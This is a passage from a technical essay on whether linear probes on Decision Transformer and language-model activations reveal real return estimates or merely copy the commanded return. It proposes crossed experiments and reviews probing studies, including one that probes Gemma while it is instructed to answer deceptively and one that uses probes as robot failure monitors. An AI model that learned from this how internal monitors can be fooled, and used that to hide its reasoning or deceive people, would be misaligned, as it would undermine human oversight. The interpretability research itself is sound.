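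The probe is linear and uses only a few coordinates, chosen for their correlation with the label in the training data. Yang and colleagues tested it on pairs of candidates whose success rates differed by at least 8 percentage points, and measured how often it ranked the better candidate higher. Guessing would score 50%.

| Basis for ranking the candidates | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own probability for the token | 50.9 |
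| Identity of the token alone | 52.2 |
| Overall size of the activations | 53.2 |
| Probe on four coordinates | 58.7 |

When Yang and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels or randomly chosen coordinates, it scored about 50%. The probe's 58.7% is only a small improvement over guessing, and two biases affect it in opposite directions. The score is probably somewhat too high because they picked the layer and number of coordinates that scored highest on the same data, and did not repeat that search for the shuffled-label test. However, the labels are noisy, which lowers the score of even a perfect probe. With 128 completions and a success rate near one half, the sampling error for each candidate is about 4.4 points, while the best and worst candidates differed by only 7.3 points on average.

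They also used a probe to steer the model. At up to 64 uncertain points in each solution, a program chose the candidate that the probe scored highest. On 100 problems not used to fit the probe, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 54.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.6 to 8.3 points. Choosing at random among the same candidates raised accuracy by 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

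The steering shows that the probe's scores contain useful information, but not that the model was already using it. The model's own probabilities were almost unrelated to which candidate was better. In the main experiments, the probe reads activations at the candidate token, when that token is already in the input. The model could not have used those activations to choose the token, though they might affect what it writes next.

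### Why a commanded return changes the problem

The three studies make it plausible that a network can carry information about its prospects without being trained to output it. Their models received no command, so the studies did not have to separate this information from one. There is also reason to expect less of it in a return-conditioned model. If the outcome of a solution helps a language model predict the next word, the model has to infer that outcome from the text. A Decision Transformer receives the correct return-to-go throughout training, so where the eventual return would help it predict an action, using the input works better than estimating the return.

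The training loss rewards estimating how likely the commanded return is after each action, because Bayes' formula for the ideal policy uses that probability. A network that computed these probabilities would contain a forecast of whether an action will meet the command, not of the average return after each action.

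## How a probe mistakes the command for an estimate

To test whether a Decision Transformer forecasts its own return, a researcher will probably start with the recorded games, because every step in them already has a return. A linear probe that predicts this return from the activations at the state token will almost certainly succeed. Hindsight labelling sets the return-to-go equal to the return that followed, so the model has already received the number the probe has to predict.

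### A label that is already in the input

Leaving aside a normalisation step, the vector for a return-to-go of R in Chen and colleagues' model is

R·**u** + **b** + **p**ₜ,

where **u** and **b** are learned and **p**ₜ marks the time step. A probe recovers R if its weights **w** satisfy **w**·**u** = 1 and respond little to **p**ₜ. Attention then carries a weaker copy to the state token, where larger weights can make up for the loss.

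A probe could recover the return-to-go even from an untrained Decision Transformer, because a network with random weights also has some vector **u**, although it forecasts nothing. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes studies that fit probes to randomised models for comparison and found that even random features carry a good deal of decodable information.

A real estimate would score far worse than the copy. In the small game with two rooms, an accurate estimate of the coin-tosser's behaviour value is 2.25 in room A and 1.5 in room B. Over all recorded steps, these two values explain only 7.5% of the variance in returns (they reduce the average squared error by 7.5% compared with always guessing the overall mean), while the copy explains 100%. Most of the variance comes from coin tosses that haven't happened yet. A near-perfect score is therefore a warning sign, because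 no one could forecast a coin-tosser's return that well from room A.

Now suppose a user commands 10 in room A, where no play can earn more than 4. What the probe predicts depends on what else the activations contain:

- If the network has no estimate of its return, the probe predicts 10.
- If the network has an accurate behaviour value of 2.25, the probe still predicts 10. The copy left no error for the behaviour value to correct, so the fit gave it no weight.
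- If the network has an accurate policy value, the prediction could be anything from 4 to 10. A well-trained model fulfils every recorded command in this game, so the policy value and the command were equal throughout the probe's training, and the fit could divide the weight between them in any proportion.

Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours the stronger of two equivalent signals in proportion to the square of its strength. If the copy of the command is three times as strong as the policy value, it gets nine tenths of the weight. With a command of 10 and a policy value of 4, the probe predicts 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. A prediction near 10 therefore doesn't rule out an internal estimate.

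Testing the probe on held-out recorded games can't show whether it reads an estimate or copies the command, because the label equals the command there too. Goal-conditioned models have the same problem. After relabelling, the goal in the input is a state the agent reached, so a probe for where the agent will end up can copy the goal.

Training the probe to make successive predictions agree doesn't help either. Xu and colleagues trained theirs this way partly because a probe fitted directly to the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question. For a total return, agreement means that each prediction equals the next reward plus the next prediction. The command meets this condition automatically because the program subtracts each reward from it. An impossible command causes a mismatch only at the end of the game, and in recorded games there is no mismatch even then.

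### Labels from the model's own runs

The obvious fix is to label the activations with the returns the model itself achieves. The researcher runs the model on a range of commands and records the returns. Averaged over many runs, these labels give the policy value, which can differ from the command.

The more strongly the command and the policy value are correlated, the more a probe can predict the policy value from the command alone. If their correlation is r, a linear probe that uses only the command explains r² of the variance in the policy value.

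| Correlation of command and policy value | Explained by the command alone | Left for a real estimate to add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

When commanded and achieved returns have a correlation of 0.9, a linear copy of the command explains 81% of the variance in achieved returns, so a probe that explains 85% is only four percentage points better. The models that follow their commands best are the hardest to study this way. Chen and colleagues found a nearly perfect match between commanded and achieved returns on Pong, so a real estimate would add almost nothing to what the command already predicts. In the slot-machine game, a user who commands each of the four recorded payouts equally often gets a correlation of only 0.28, so a linear copy explains 8%.

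Even the remaining 0.19 can't all be credited to an estimate. Part of it is luck if each label comes from a single run, and another part may come from a curved relationship with the command. Suppose a robot meets every command up to 50 and gets exactly 50 whenever the command is higher, and the researcher spreads the commands evenly from 0 to 100. The correlation is then 0.89, and a linear copy of the command explains 80% of the variance. A probe with a hidden layer can learn that the outcome levels off at 50 and explain the other 20% using only the command. Such a probe has learned the robot's limits from the training labels, and the robot's network may not represent those limits at all.

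### Earlier returns and the clock

Hiding the current return-to-go from the model does not remove the information, because it equals an earlier return token minus the rewards received since then, as Wang and colleagues' analysis implies. In the small game, a model that was given a return of 4 in room A and earned 1 point by going left has enough information to compute the hidden 3 in room B. When all the reward comes at the end, as in the key-and-door world, any earlier return token in the window is the same as the hidden one.

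The time step is another shortcut, since its vector **p**ₜ is part of every token, including the state token. If episodes have a fixed length and rewards arrive steadily, the number of steps left predicts most of the variation in the remaining return. In a hypothetical game, episodes last 1,000 steps and players earn between 4 and 6 points per step, with all rates in that range equally common. A probe that multiplies the remaining steps by 5 explains about 95% of the variance in the remaining return, although it makes the same prediction for every player at a given time step.

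Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, deliberately use time remaining as a label. They fit linear probes to the activations of π0.5, a robot model that takes camera images, joint readings and a written instruction. At step *t* of a successful demonstration lasting *T* steps, the label is 1 − *t*/*T*. While the robot works, a monitor compares the probe's prediction with the value expected from the average demonstration length and raises an alarm if the robot seems to be falling behind. The monitor distinguished failures from successes with an AUC of about 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on real tasks.

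This works because π0.5 doesn't receive the time step as one of those inputs. If demonstrations average 200 steps and a robot is still struggling with its first object at step 100, the probe might predict from the scene that 0.9 of the task remains, when the expected value is 0.5. In a model that receives the time step, the probe could use it to fit the same labels. It would then predict 0.5 for the stuck robot, which wouldn't trigger the alarm.

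### When a target probe reads the state

A researcher might instead train a probe to predict the return-to-go in order to find where the model stores its target. On recorded games, this is the same probe as before, trained on the same activations and labels. It can therefore fail in the opposite direction, by tracking how good the state is instead of the command.

In the key-and-door world, every recorded agent that reaches the third room without the key has a return-to-go of 0. A probe can get all these cases right by detecting that the key is missing. If a user commands a return of 1 and the agent misses the key, the commanded return-to-go stays at 1 but the probe predicts 0. The researcher might conclude that the model has abandoned its target.

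The quality of the copy determines which error is more likely. Suppose the return is the behaviour value V plus luck with variance λ, and the activations contain the return-to-go plus unrelated noise with variance σ². The best linear probe on recorded games is then

(1 − k) × V + k × (noisy copy), with k = λ / (λ + σ²).

With a perfect copy, k is 1 and the probe does not use the state. As the copy gets noisier, the probe relies more on the state. This is a risk in models like the one for the Ant robot, where Tanaka and colleagues found that the state token used very little information from the return tokens.

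A blend can be more misleading than either extreme. If the noise has three times the variance of the luck, k is 1/4. Under a command of 10 in room A, the probe's average prediction is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2.25, or about 4.2. This number mixes an impossible command with the average result of a player who tosses a coin, and it would change with the command even if the model's play did not. It still looks like a sensible forecast, because the best play in that room earns 4.

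### One command for every run

People usually run these models under one high command. Fitting a probe to such runs doesn't rule out the mistake. A constant can't predict a varying label, but the return-to-go is constant only at the first step. After that, it equals the initial command minus the rewards collected so far, and past rewards often help predict future ones.

For example, two robots start with a command of 1,000. Halfway through the episode, the better one has collected 400 points and will collect another 400, while the other has collected 200 and will collect another 200. Their returns-to-go are 600 and 800. A probe that subtracts the return-to-go from 1,000 predicts both remaining returns correctly. If the user then commands 2,000 and the robots behave as before, their returns-to-go at the halfway point are 1,600 and 1,800, and the same probe predicts −600 and −800.

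At the first step, the command is always 1,000, so the runs don't determine how the probe responds to it. A probe that adds half the command and subtracts 500 makes the same predictions on these runs as an otherwise identical probe that ignores the command. A penalty on large weights discourages the first kind of probe, but it can't correct an error that never appears in the data.

### A value probe that found the ball

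Dumas, Laurito and colleagues ran into a related problem with agents that play Pong in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*. These agents receive no commanded return. They learned by a conventional method that trains a policy network to choose actions and a value network to predict returns. Dumas and colleagues mostly studied an agent that keeps the two networks separate, so they could ask whether the policy network also contains a value estimate.

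One attempt to find an internal value estimate without labels used a probe trained with an adaptation of contrast-consistent search. Each moment of a game gives two inputs, one from each player's point of view. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the two values should sum to zero. The probe learns to satisfy this condition, and an extra term in the loss function penalizes predicting zero everywhere.

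The probe found something value-like in late layers of the value network, but in certain layers of the policy network it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both features satisfy the consistency condition perfectly, since a ball on one player's side is always on the opponent's far side. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) had proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition of the original technique, which was meant to find what language models know. In the paper's experiments, unsupervised methods tended to find whatever feature was most prominent.

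Dumas and colleagues report that they could identify values in the policy network only with a supervised probe, trained with the value network's outputs as labels. But those outputs changed little until the ball had passed the agent, so a probe could match many of them by detecting that the ball had gone by, without forecasting anything.

The researchers describe the project as an initial exploration. They judged the probes from visualisations and did not measure how well the predictions matched the true returns or the agent's own value estimates. They also did not thoroughly test their attempt to remove the two ball features. The study is therefore a useful example of the error, but it does not show how common the error is.

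### What the standard checks catch

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the best-known check on whether a probe finds the answer in the activations or learns the task by itself. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

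In part-of-speech tagging, a probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real task and 92.8% accurate on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task but 71.2% accurate on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points.

A selectivity check, which compares a probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on random ones, would not catch a probe that copies the command. Copying requires only one direction in the activations and no memorisation. If each possible return had a random label, a linear probe that relied on that direction would do badly, so its selectivity would be high.

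A newer control tests whether position alone explains a probe's score. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation taken from a language model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe can score well by detecting only position. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the true labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average AUC of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another, so they detect more than position. Shuffling returns among activations from the same time step would likewise expose a Decision Transformer probe that detects only the time step. It would not expose a probe that copies the command, because shuffling also separates each return from its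 command.

Belinkov argues more broadly that probes don't show whether the model uses the information they find. In one study he describes, probes recovered a property that had been the same in every training example, so the model did not need to learn it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, and then testing those hypotheses by changing the activations or by other means.

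*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) comes closest to the problem of a probe mistaking the command for an estimate. It considers a probe that should measure a target T but may also respond to a *nuisance* N, another attribute that tends to occur with T. If T and N are each either 0 or 1, the score T + 0.5N is 1 or 1.5 when T is present and 0 or 0.5 when it is absent, so it separates the two cases as perfectly as T itself. But it also changes when only N changes.

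Klein tested this on two language models by training many probes on data in which T and N matched 90% of the time, then editing texts to change only N. One set of probes was meant to measure whether a restaurant review praised the service. Among the Qwen probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent, changing only the opinion of the food moved the score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. For probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses, changing the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap.

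The probes' training data caused most of this. Reviewers use the first person about equally often in positive and negative product reviews. But when Klein selected reviews so that first-person wording correlated with negative sentiment, sentiment probes depended on it at least as much as on negation, which is more common in negative reviews in general. When the selected data had no such correlation, the systematic effect mostly disappeared.

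For a return probe, the policy value is the target (T) and the command is the nuisance (N). Klein's strongest condition, a 90% match between two evenly split attributes, is a correlation of 0.8, so it is milder than the case where command and policy value correlate at 0.9. On hindsight-labelled data, the command matches the probe's label every time. Klein's experiments used texts and two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the percentages don't apply to robots or games, but the arithmetic of T + 0.5N does.

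Training a probe on uncorrelated data may not stop it from responding to the wrong variable. In the restaurant reviews, the model represented opinions of food and service along similar directions, and some probes still responded to the food after such training. When Klein increased the overlap between the two directions in a simulation, the probes became much more sensitive to the nuisance variable, while the accuracy of the standard probes fell by at most 0.03. If a Decision Transformer represents its command and its estimate along similar directions, a probe could respond to both even after training on runs where the two were unrelated.

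## Experiments that tell the two apart

Telling a copied command from a real estimate requires situations where the two should differ by a known amount. Such situations are easy to create in the key-and-door world, because one early event determines whether success is still possible.

### A crossed design in the key-and-door world

The following experiment is a proposal, not a published study. It combines two conditions of the key, held or missed, with two commands, 1 or 0. Chen and colleagues describe 1 and 0 as requests for success and failure, but they report no results for a command of 0 on this task. The experiment has four steps:

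1. The researcher scripts two walks through the first room. Both take the same number of steps and end on the same square, but only one picks up the key.
2. The researcher feeds each walk to a trained Decision Transformer twice, once with every return-to-go set to 1 and once with every return-to-go set to 0. The number stays the same along the walk because no reward arrives before the door.
3. In a later room, the researcher saves the activations at the state token and applies a return probe to them.
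4. The model plays on from that point many times, which gives its policy value.

The table lists what the probe should predict if it reads each quantity.

| Key | Command | Copy of the command | Behaviour value | Policy value | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 1 | 1 | 0.155 | about 0.95 | 1 |
| Held | 0 | 0 | 0.155 | 0, if the model obeys | 1 |
| Missed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

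The behaviour value of 0.155 again assumes that random players pick up the key in a fifth of episodes. The 0.95 comes from the model that succeeded in 94.6% of whole episodes. No episode can succeed without the key, so that model's success rate once it holds the key must be at least that high.

When the agent has missed the key but the command is 1, every value is 0, so a probe that predicts 1 is copying the command. The training data contain no such episode, so nobody can predict how the model will act, but its actions can't change the result.

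When the agent holds the key and the command is 0, the three values differ. A perfectly trained model would never take the last step through the door, because no recorded episode with a return of 0 contains that step. A real model may sometimes take it. Most recorded agents that held the key failed by wandering, so a command of 0 mostly produces wandering, and a wandering agent sometimes finds the door. Tanaka and colleagues found that the standard model often misses its target return, so the researcher has to measure the policy value here. If it were 0.15, this cell would no longer separate the policy value from the behaviour value.

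A single cell can also mislead when the probe blends two quantities. Half the command plus half the optimal value gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 down the table, which could pass for a cautious forecast. One sum over all four cells exposes the blend:

D = (held, 1) − (held, 0) − (missed, 1) + (missed, 0).

D is 0 for the command (1 − 0 − 1 + 0), the behaviour value, the optimal value and any weighted sum of the three. For an obedient model's policy value, D is about 0.95, because the policy value is the only one of the four that depends on the command and the key in combination.

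Other features could depend on the combination too, such as a feature for "walk to the door now" that is active only when the agent holds the key and the command is 1. Chen and colleagues write that the environment places the agent in each room in turn. If it does so on a timer, nothing the agent does in the second room affects the return. A well-trained model then has no plan there that a probe could detect instead of a value, but it also has no use for a value. In the third room it has both a plan and a use for a value. A positive result would therefore be more convincing in the second room than in the third, but a negative result in the second room would be only weak evidence about the third. Running the same test on an untrained network would show how large D can get from random combinations of the inputs.

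### Labels from repeated runs

To measure the policy value, the researcher saves the simulator's state and the model's context, restarts from that point *N* times under the same command, and averages the returns. If each return is 0 or 1 and the success rate is *p*, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). When *p* is 0.5, that is 0.05 for 100 runs and 0.025 for 400.

The same saved state also yields the other labels. Runs by the random player give the behaviour value, and a search for the shortest path to the door gives the optimal value. A researcher can then fit three probes to the same activations and compare them.

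The program draws a new command at every step in the multi-game model of Lee and colleagues, so the researcher must either hold the command fixed for the whole run or treat the drawing of commands as part of the policy. These two choices give different policy values.

Averaging removes luck from the labels, but the command still predicts them. If all four cells are equally common and the model always succeeds when it has the key and the command is 1, the command alone explains a third of the variance in policy value.

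### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a way to subtract what a known variable explains. Researchers often fit one probe to the activations and another to a baseline, such as the identity of a word, and compare the two scores. This comparison fails when the activations and the baseline contain different parts of the answer. For example, a network might represent grammatical category only for ambiguous words. Most words are unambiguous, so the baseline would score higher and the network would seem to encode nothing about grammar.

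In conditional probing, both probes receive the baseline:

gain = score(baseline and activations) − score(baseline alone).

With the command as the baseline, the gain measures what the activations add to it. In the crossed design, linear probes for the policy value would score as follows:

| Input to the probe | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Command | 1/3 |
| Key | 1/3 |
| Command and key | 2/3 |
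| Policy value | 1 |

Suppose the only relevant information in the activations is whether the agent has picked up the key. The usual comparison gives 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, while the conditional gain is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The activations do add information, but a record of having picked up the key is not an estimate of the return. The baseline should therefore also include the key, which reduces the gain to 0 for this network but leaves it at 1/3 for one that represents its policy value.

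The result also depends on what the probe can compute. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply the command by the key, so it would predict the policy value perfectly from the baseline, and the gain would be 0 even for a network with a real estimate. Hewitt and colleagues make this dependence explicit by measuring usable information, which is how much an input lowers the uncertainty about a label for a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones. Standard information theory allows unlimited computation, so activations can never add information to a network's full input, because the network computed them from it. With a limited family of probes, activations can add usable information, because the network has done computation that the probe could not.

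The tests covered two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, with the word-level input layer as the baseline. In ELMo, the usual comparison found 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditioning on the baseline gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between layers was a loss of information already in the word. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that the input layer lacked also lasted into deeper layers than the usual comparison suggested. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern.

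### Predicting activations from both quantities

An encoding probe works in the opposite direction, predicting the activations from several known quantities at once. The researcher then drops one quantity, refits the probe, and measures how much less of the variance in the activations it explains.

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) applied this to models of speech and text. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet dropping the speech sounds from the encoding probe reduced the variance it explained more than dropping the speaker did. After further training to recognise speakers, the model's top layers still let an ordinary probe identify speech sounds. But dropping the sounds from the encoding probe now made almost no difference, while dropping the speaker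 left nearly all the variance unexplained. A probe's accuracy on a quantity is therefore a poor guide to how much of the representation that quantity accounts for.

For a Decision Transformer, a linear version would predict each of the 128 activations at the state token as

a + b₁ × command + b₂ × key + b₃ × policy value.

In the crossed design, the policy value is not a weighted sum of the command and the key, so if the network represents the policy value, dropping it from the probe should increase the error. The method fails on recorded games because the return that followed equals the return-to-go, so when either one is dropped, the probe can use the other instead.

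Shen and colleagues point out that the method finds associations, not causes, and that their linear version can miss curved relationships. A set of features also tends to contribute more when it contains more numbers, which matters for a return estimate because it is a single number. The estimate might explain only 1% of the variance in the vector and still determine the action, while later layers might never use something that explains a large share of the variance.

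### Positions that the command has not reached

Another approach is to read the activations at any token before the command, because the causal mask prevents the command from influencing them.

The standard Decision Transformer has no such token, because each state token follows the return-to-go for the same step. Reading one token earlier, at the previous action, doesn't help because that position can attend to the previous return-to-go, which differs from the current one by a single reward. The masked variant that Wang and colleagues tested hides the old return tokens but leaves the current one visible. For Atari games, a separate network converts each image to a vector before the transformer processes it. That vector doesn't depend on the command, but it precedes all of the transformer's computation, so it contains only what the image encoder extracts.

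In the multi-game model, the image comes before the return for the same step. The attention mask lets the 36 image tokens attend to one another but not to the return that follows. Changing only the current commanded return therefore does not change the activations at the image tokens, so a probe on those activations can't be copying that command.

A probe on the newest image could still pick up a copy of an older command, because the model's window holds four frames and the newest image follows three earlier returns, along with the actions and rewards for those steps. Only the image tokens in the oldest frame precede every return in the window. Even a successful probe there would not reveal a hidden estimate, because the model is trained to predict the return from the last image token.

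Wang and colleagues' design allows a cleaner test. Its transformer receives only observations and actions, its training loss is computed only on actions, and the latest return-to-go enters after the last transformer layer. Past actions can still reveal the command, since a model commanded to succeed walks toward the key. The scripted walks in the crossed design prevent this, because the actions are the same under both commands. Wang and colleagues' model also seems able to learn tasks with a single late reward. In the tile game 2048, where the only reward was for making a 128 tile, it scored 0.93, the same as the standard model.

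The policy value depends on the command, so a position that the command has not reached cannot contain the policy value under that command. It can contain the behaviour value, the optimal value, or an average of the policy value over the commands the model usually receives. In the crossed design, a probe at such a position in Wang and colleagues' transformer must give the same prediction for commands of 1 and 0. The probe could show that the network represents holding the key as valuable, but not that the network predicts its own result.

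### Values that a model represents but does not follow

A model can represent the value of its options and still choose badly. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three language models acting as agents: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. The prompts gave the models a goal but no commanded return.

In one task, Grid, the agent had to reach a goal square on a five-by-five map within 24 steps. It saw only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt listed everything it had discovered so far. In the other, WebShop, the agent had to buy a product from a simulated online shop that matched an instruction, and it received a final reward between 0 and 1.

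In Grid, the label for a move was the length of the shortest remaining path on the map discovered so far, counting unknown cells as free. This is close to an optimal value, given what the agent knows. In WebShop, Luo and colleagues had the model continue 40 times after clicking each candidate product and used the average final reward as the label, which is a policy value. With 40 runs, the standard error for one product can be as high as 0.08, so the labels may misrank two products that are nearly equal.

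Linear probes read the activations before the model had written anything. Because each probe compared actions at the same moment, with the same goal in the prompt, it could not succeed by copying the goal. In Grid, the probes also ranked moves correctly where an obstacle forced a detour and ranking by distance alone was wrong. In WebShop, they ordered about 80% of product pairs correctly.

The next table compares the probe's preferred action with the model's own choice.

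| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | 62.2% | 37.5% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS 20B | 42.5% | 39.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% |

The model was right and the probe wrong in at most 1.8% of states in Grid and between 8.3% and 12.7% in WebShop. When a model chose a worse move in Grid, the probe identified the best one at least 95% of the time.

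Part of this success may come from calculation done by the probe. Another set of probes recovered the complete map from the same activations in 72% to 80% of cases, and the Grid labels can be calculated from the map, the goal and the agent's position. A linear probe can do only a little of that calculation, and the detours suggest that the models did much of it. A conditional probe with the map as its baseline would measure how much the models did.

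### Pushing activations along two directions

Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models follow the values. They added a vector to the activations at one layer and measured how far the model's preference shifted toward the action with the highest decoded value. One vector followed the direction that the probe reads. When scaled to produce a chosen change in the decoded values, it had little effect at any layer. A larger vector in the same direction worked at some layers, but with no consistent pattern across tasks.

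They derived the other vector from the way activations naturally change when values change. For Grid, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether one cell was blocked or free. They recorded the change in the four decoded distances, Δv, and in the activations, Δh, and fitted a matrix *B* so that *B*Δv came as close as possible to Δh. To favour one move over another, they multiplied *B* by the desired change in the distances and added the result to the activations. For WebShop, they compared two products on the same page. These edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently, especially in late layers. Neither random vectors of the same length nor vectors from scrambled versions of *B* reproduced the pattern.

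An example with two activations shows how the directions can differ. Suppose one activation equals the value *v*, and the other equals *v* plus an unrelated quantity *n*. The best probe for *v* reads only the first activation, so a push along the probe's direction changes only that one. If later layers read only the second, the push has no effect on them, but a natural change in *v* does because it alters both activations. A push along a probe's direction can therefore fail even when the model uses the value.

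A successful push is also ambiguous, because marking a cell as blocked changes the map as well as the values. Luo and colleagues don't assume that only the value information changes. The edit may work because it resembles information that a path is blocked. A successful push therefore shows that something associated with value can change the choice, but not that the model normally chooses by comparing values.

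In a final test, a probe picked the preferred action at each step and the natural-change edit pushed the model toward it.

| Task and model | Measure | Without edits | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | success rate | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | success rate | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | success rate | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | average reward | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS 20B | average reward | 0.417 | 0.458 |
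| WebShop, Qwen 32B | average reward | 0.358 | 0.452 |

The largest gain in WebShop, from 0.358 to 0.452, was measured on 454 episodes with at least one choice between several products. The edits changed 55.1% of the decisions tested there. The share of invalid actions also fell from 9.7% to 6.2%, which may account for some of the gain. In Grid, each model played 100 maps, so the smallest improvement is a net six maps and could be due to chance. The program also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the valid move that the probe scored highest, so the edits may not account for all of the improvement.

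The results show that an outside program can improve decisions by acting on the information in the activations, but they don't show why the models failed to act on it unaided.

### Features that a probe reads and features that drive the output

A probe's direction can mix features that the model uses with features that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two kinds with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Their probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

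They ranked 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely a feature's direction aligned with the probe, and the other how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to the feature. The top 100 of each ranking had only 12 features in common. They then removed small sets of features from the activations and counted how often the answer changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed |
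|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 |
| High in the probe ranking only | 6% |
| Chosen at random | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it. Removing the features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's reading by 24%, but it changed fewer answers than removing the features high in both rankings, which changed the reading by 5%. The difference in answers changed was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when the features were chosen on one half of the statements and tested on the other.

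The probe's direction had some effect on behaviour, since removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of answers. Removing 16 features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and how strongly they were active changed 17.6%, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features. Alignment alone is misleading because a feature can point in the probe's direction but rarely be active.

Even a feature that changes the output may not represent what the probe's name suggests. In one test on 800 statements, removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The features push the model toward "True" whether or not the statement is true. Tiwari and colleagues also note that most of their evidence comes from one model and one layer.

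A Decision Transformer adds another complication because the command drives its actions. If a return probe partly copies the command, the features it shares with the output may represent the command. Removing them would then change the actions, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model acts on an estimate. Before removing any feature, the researcher should check that it follows the policy-value column of the crossed design, especially that it stays low when the agent has missed the key and the command is 1.

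## What it takes to show that a model plans toward its input

If a feature passes the crossed design and removing it changes the agent's moves, the model has an estimate of its return that affects what it does. An estimate can do this without the model planning toward the command. For example, the model might simply move faster whenever its estimate is high.

### Four premises

To say that a model plans toward its input is to claim four things:

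1. The model's activations represent the commanded outcome.
2. The model predicts the outcomes of several candidate actions.
3. It compares those predictions with the command.
4. It takes the action it takes because of that comparison.

If a user commands 2 in room A of the small game, a planner compares the command with what each move can yield (2 points for going right, 4 or 1 for going left) and goes right. The five-row lookup table also goes right because its entry for "A, 2" is "right", but it doesn't predict or compare anything.

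Decoding the command from the activations therefore supports only the first premise, because the table also needs the command to select the right row. If changing the command changes the action, then the model uses the command, but so do the table and the rules Bloom found in his gridworld model.

A value estimate without a comparison supports only the premise about prediction. A single value for the current state barely supports even that, because it doesn't rank the available moves. Separate estimates for each move are better evidence, but a model can have them and still choose badly, as the language models in the Grid and WebShop experiments did. And a model that always takes the move with the highest estimate would collect 4 points in room A even if the user commanded 2.

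Evidence of a comparison has to involve the command and the predictions together. A researcher could look for the activations that represent "left leads to 4" and "right leads to 2", and swap them:

| Predictions in the model | Choice under a command of 4 | Choice under a command of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left 4, right 2 | left | right |
| Left 2, right 4 (swapped) | right | left |

Only a model that compares the two should produce all four entries. The lookup table has no predictions to swap, and a model that maximises its return would produce the same entries in each column.

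Some systems make these steps visible. In Doctor, a program outside the network compares a critic's predictions with the command. The Trajectory Transformer, a 2021 model related to the Decision Transformer, predicts future states and rewards as well as actions. A beam search then extends several candidate futures at once and keeps the most promising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the Trajectory Transformer as closer to a learned simulator with a planner attached, and the Decision Transformer as closer to a conditional policy. If a Decision Transformer plans, it has to carry out all of these steps inside its activations.

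### Four hard cases

Behaviour alone can rule out some explanations. The table compares a planner with two kinds of imitator. A rule-based imitator has learned which actions went with which commands and features in its data. An imitator of planners has learned from records of planners, and may have learned to plan as they do or only to repeat their usual actions.

| Situation | Planner | Rule-based imitator | Imitator of planners |
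|---|---|---|---|
| The command is out of reach | Takes the action whose predicted outcome is closest | Extends the trend in its data | Copies what the planners did when they fell short, if the data show it |
| The command is below the usual result | Holds back once it has met the target | Holds back only if the data contain such low returns | Holds back only if some planners had low targets |
| A wall blocks the route midway | Looks for another route | Turns at the wall, then applies its usual rules | Finds another route if the detour resembles a recorded one |
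| Two routes have equal returns | May take either | Takes each as often as the recorded players did | Breaks the tie as the planners did |

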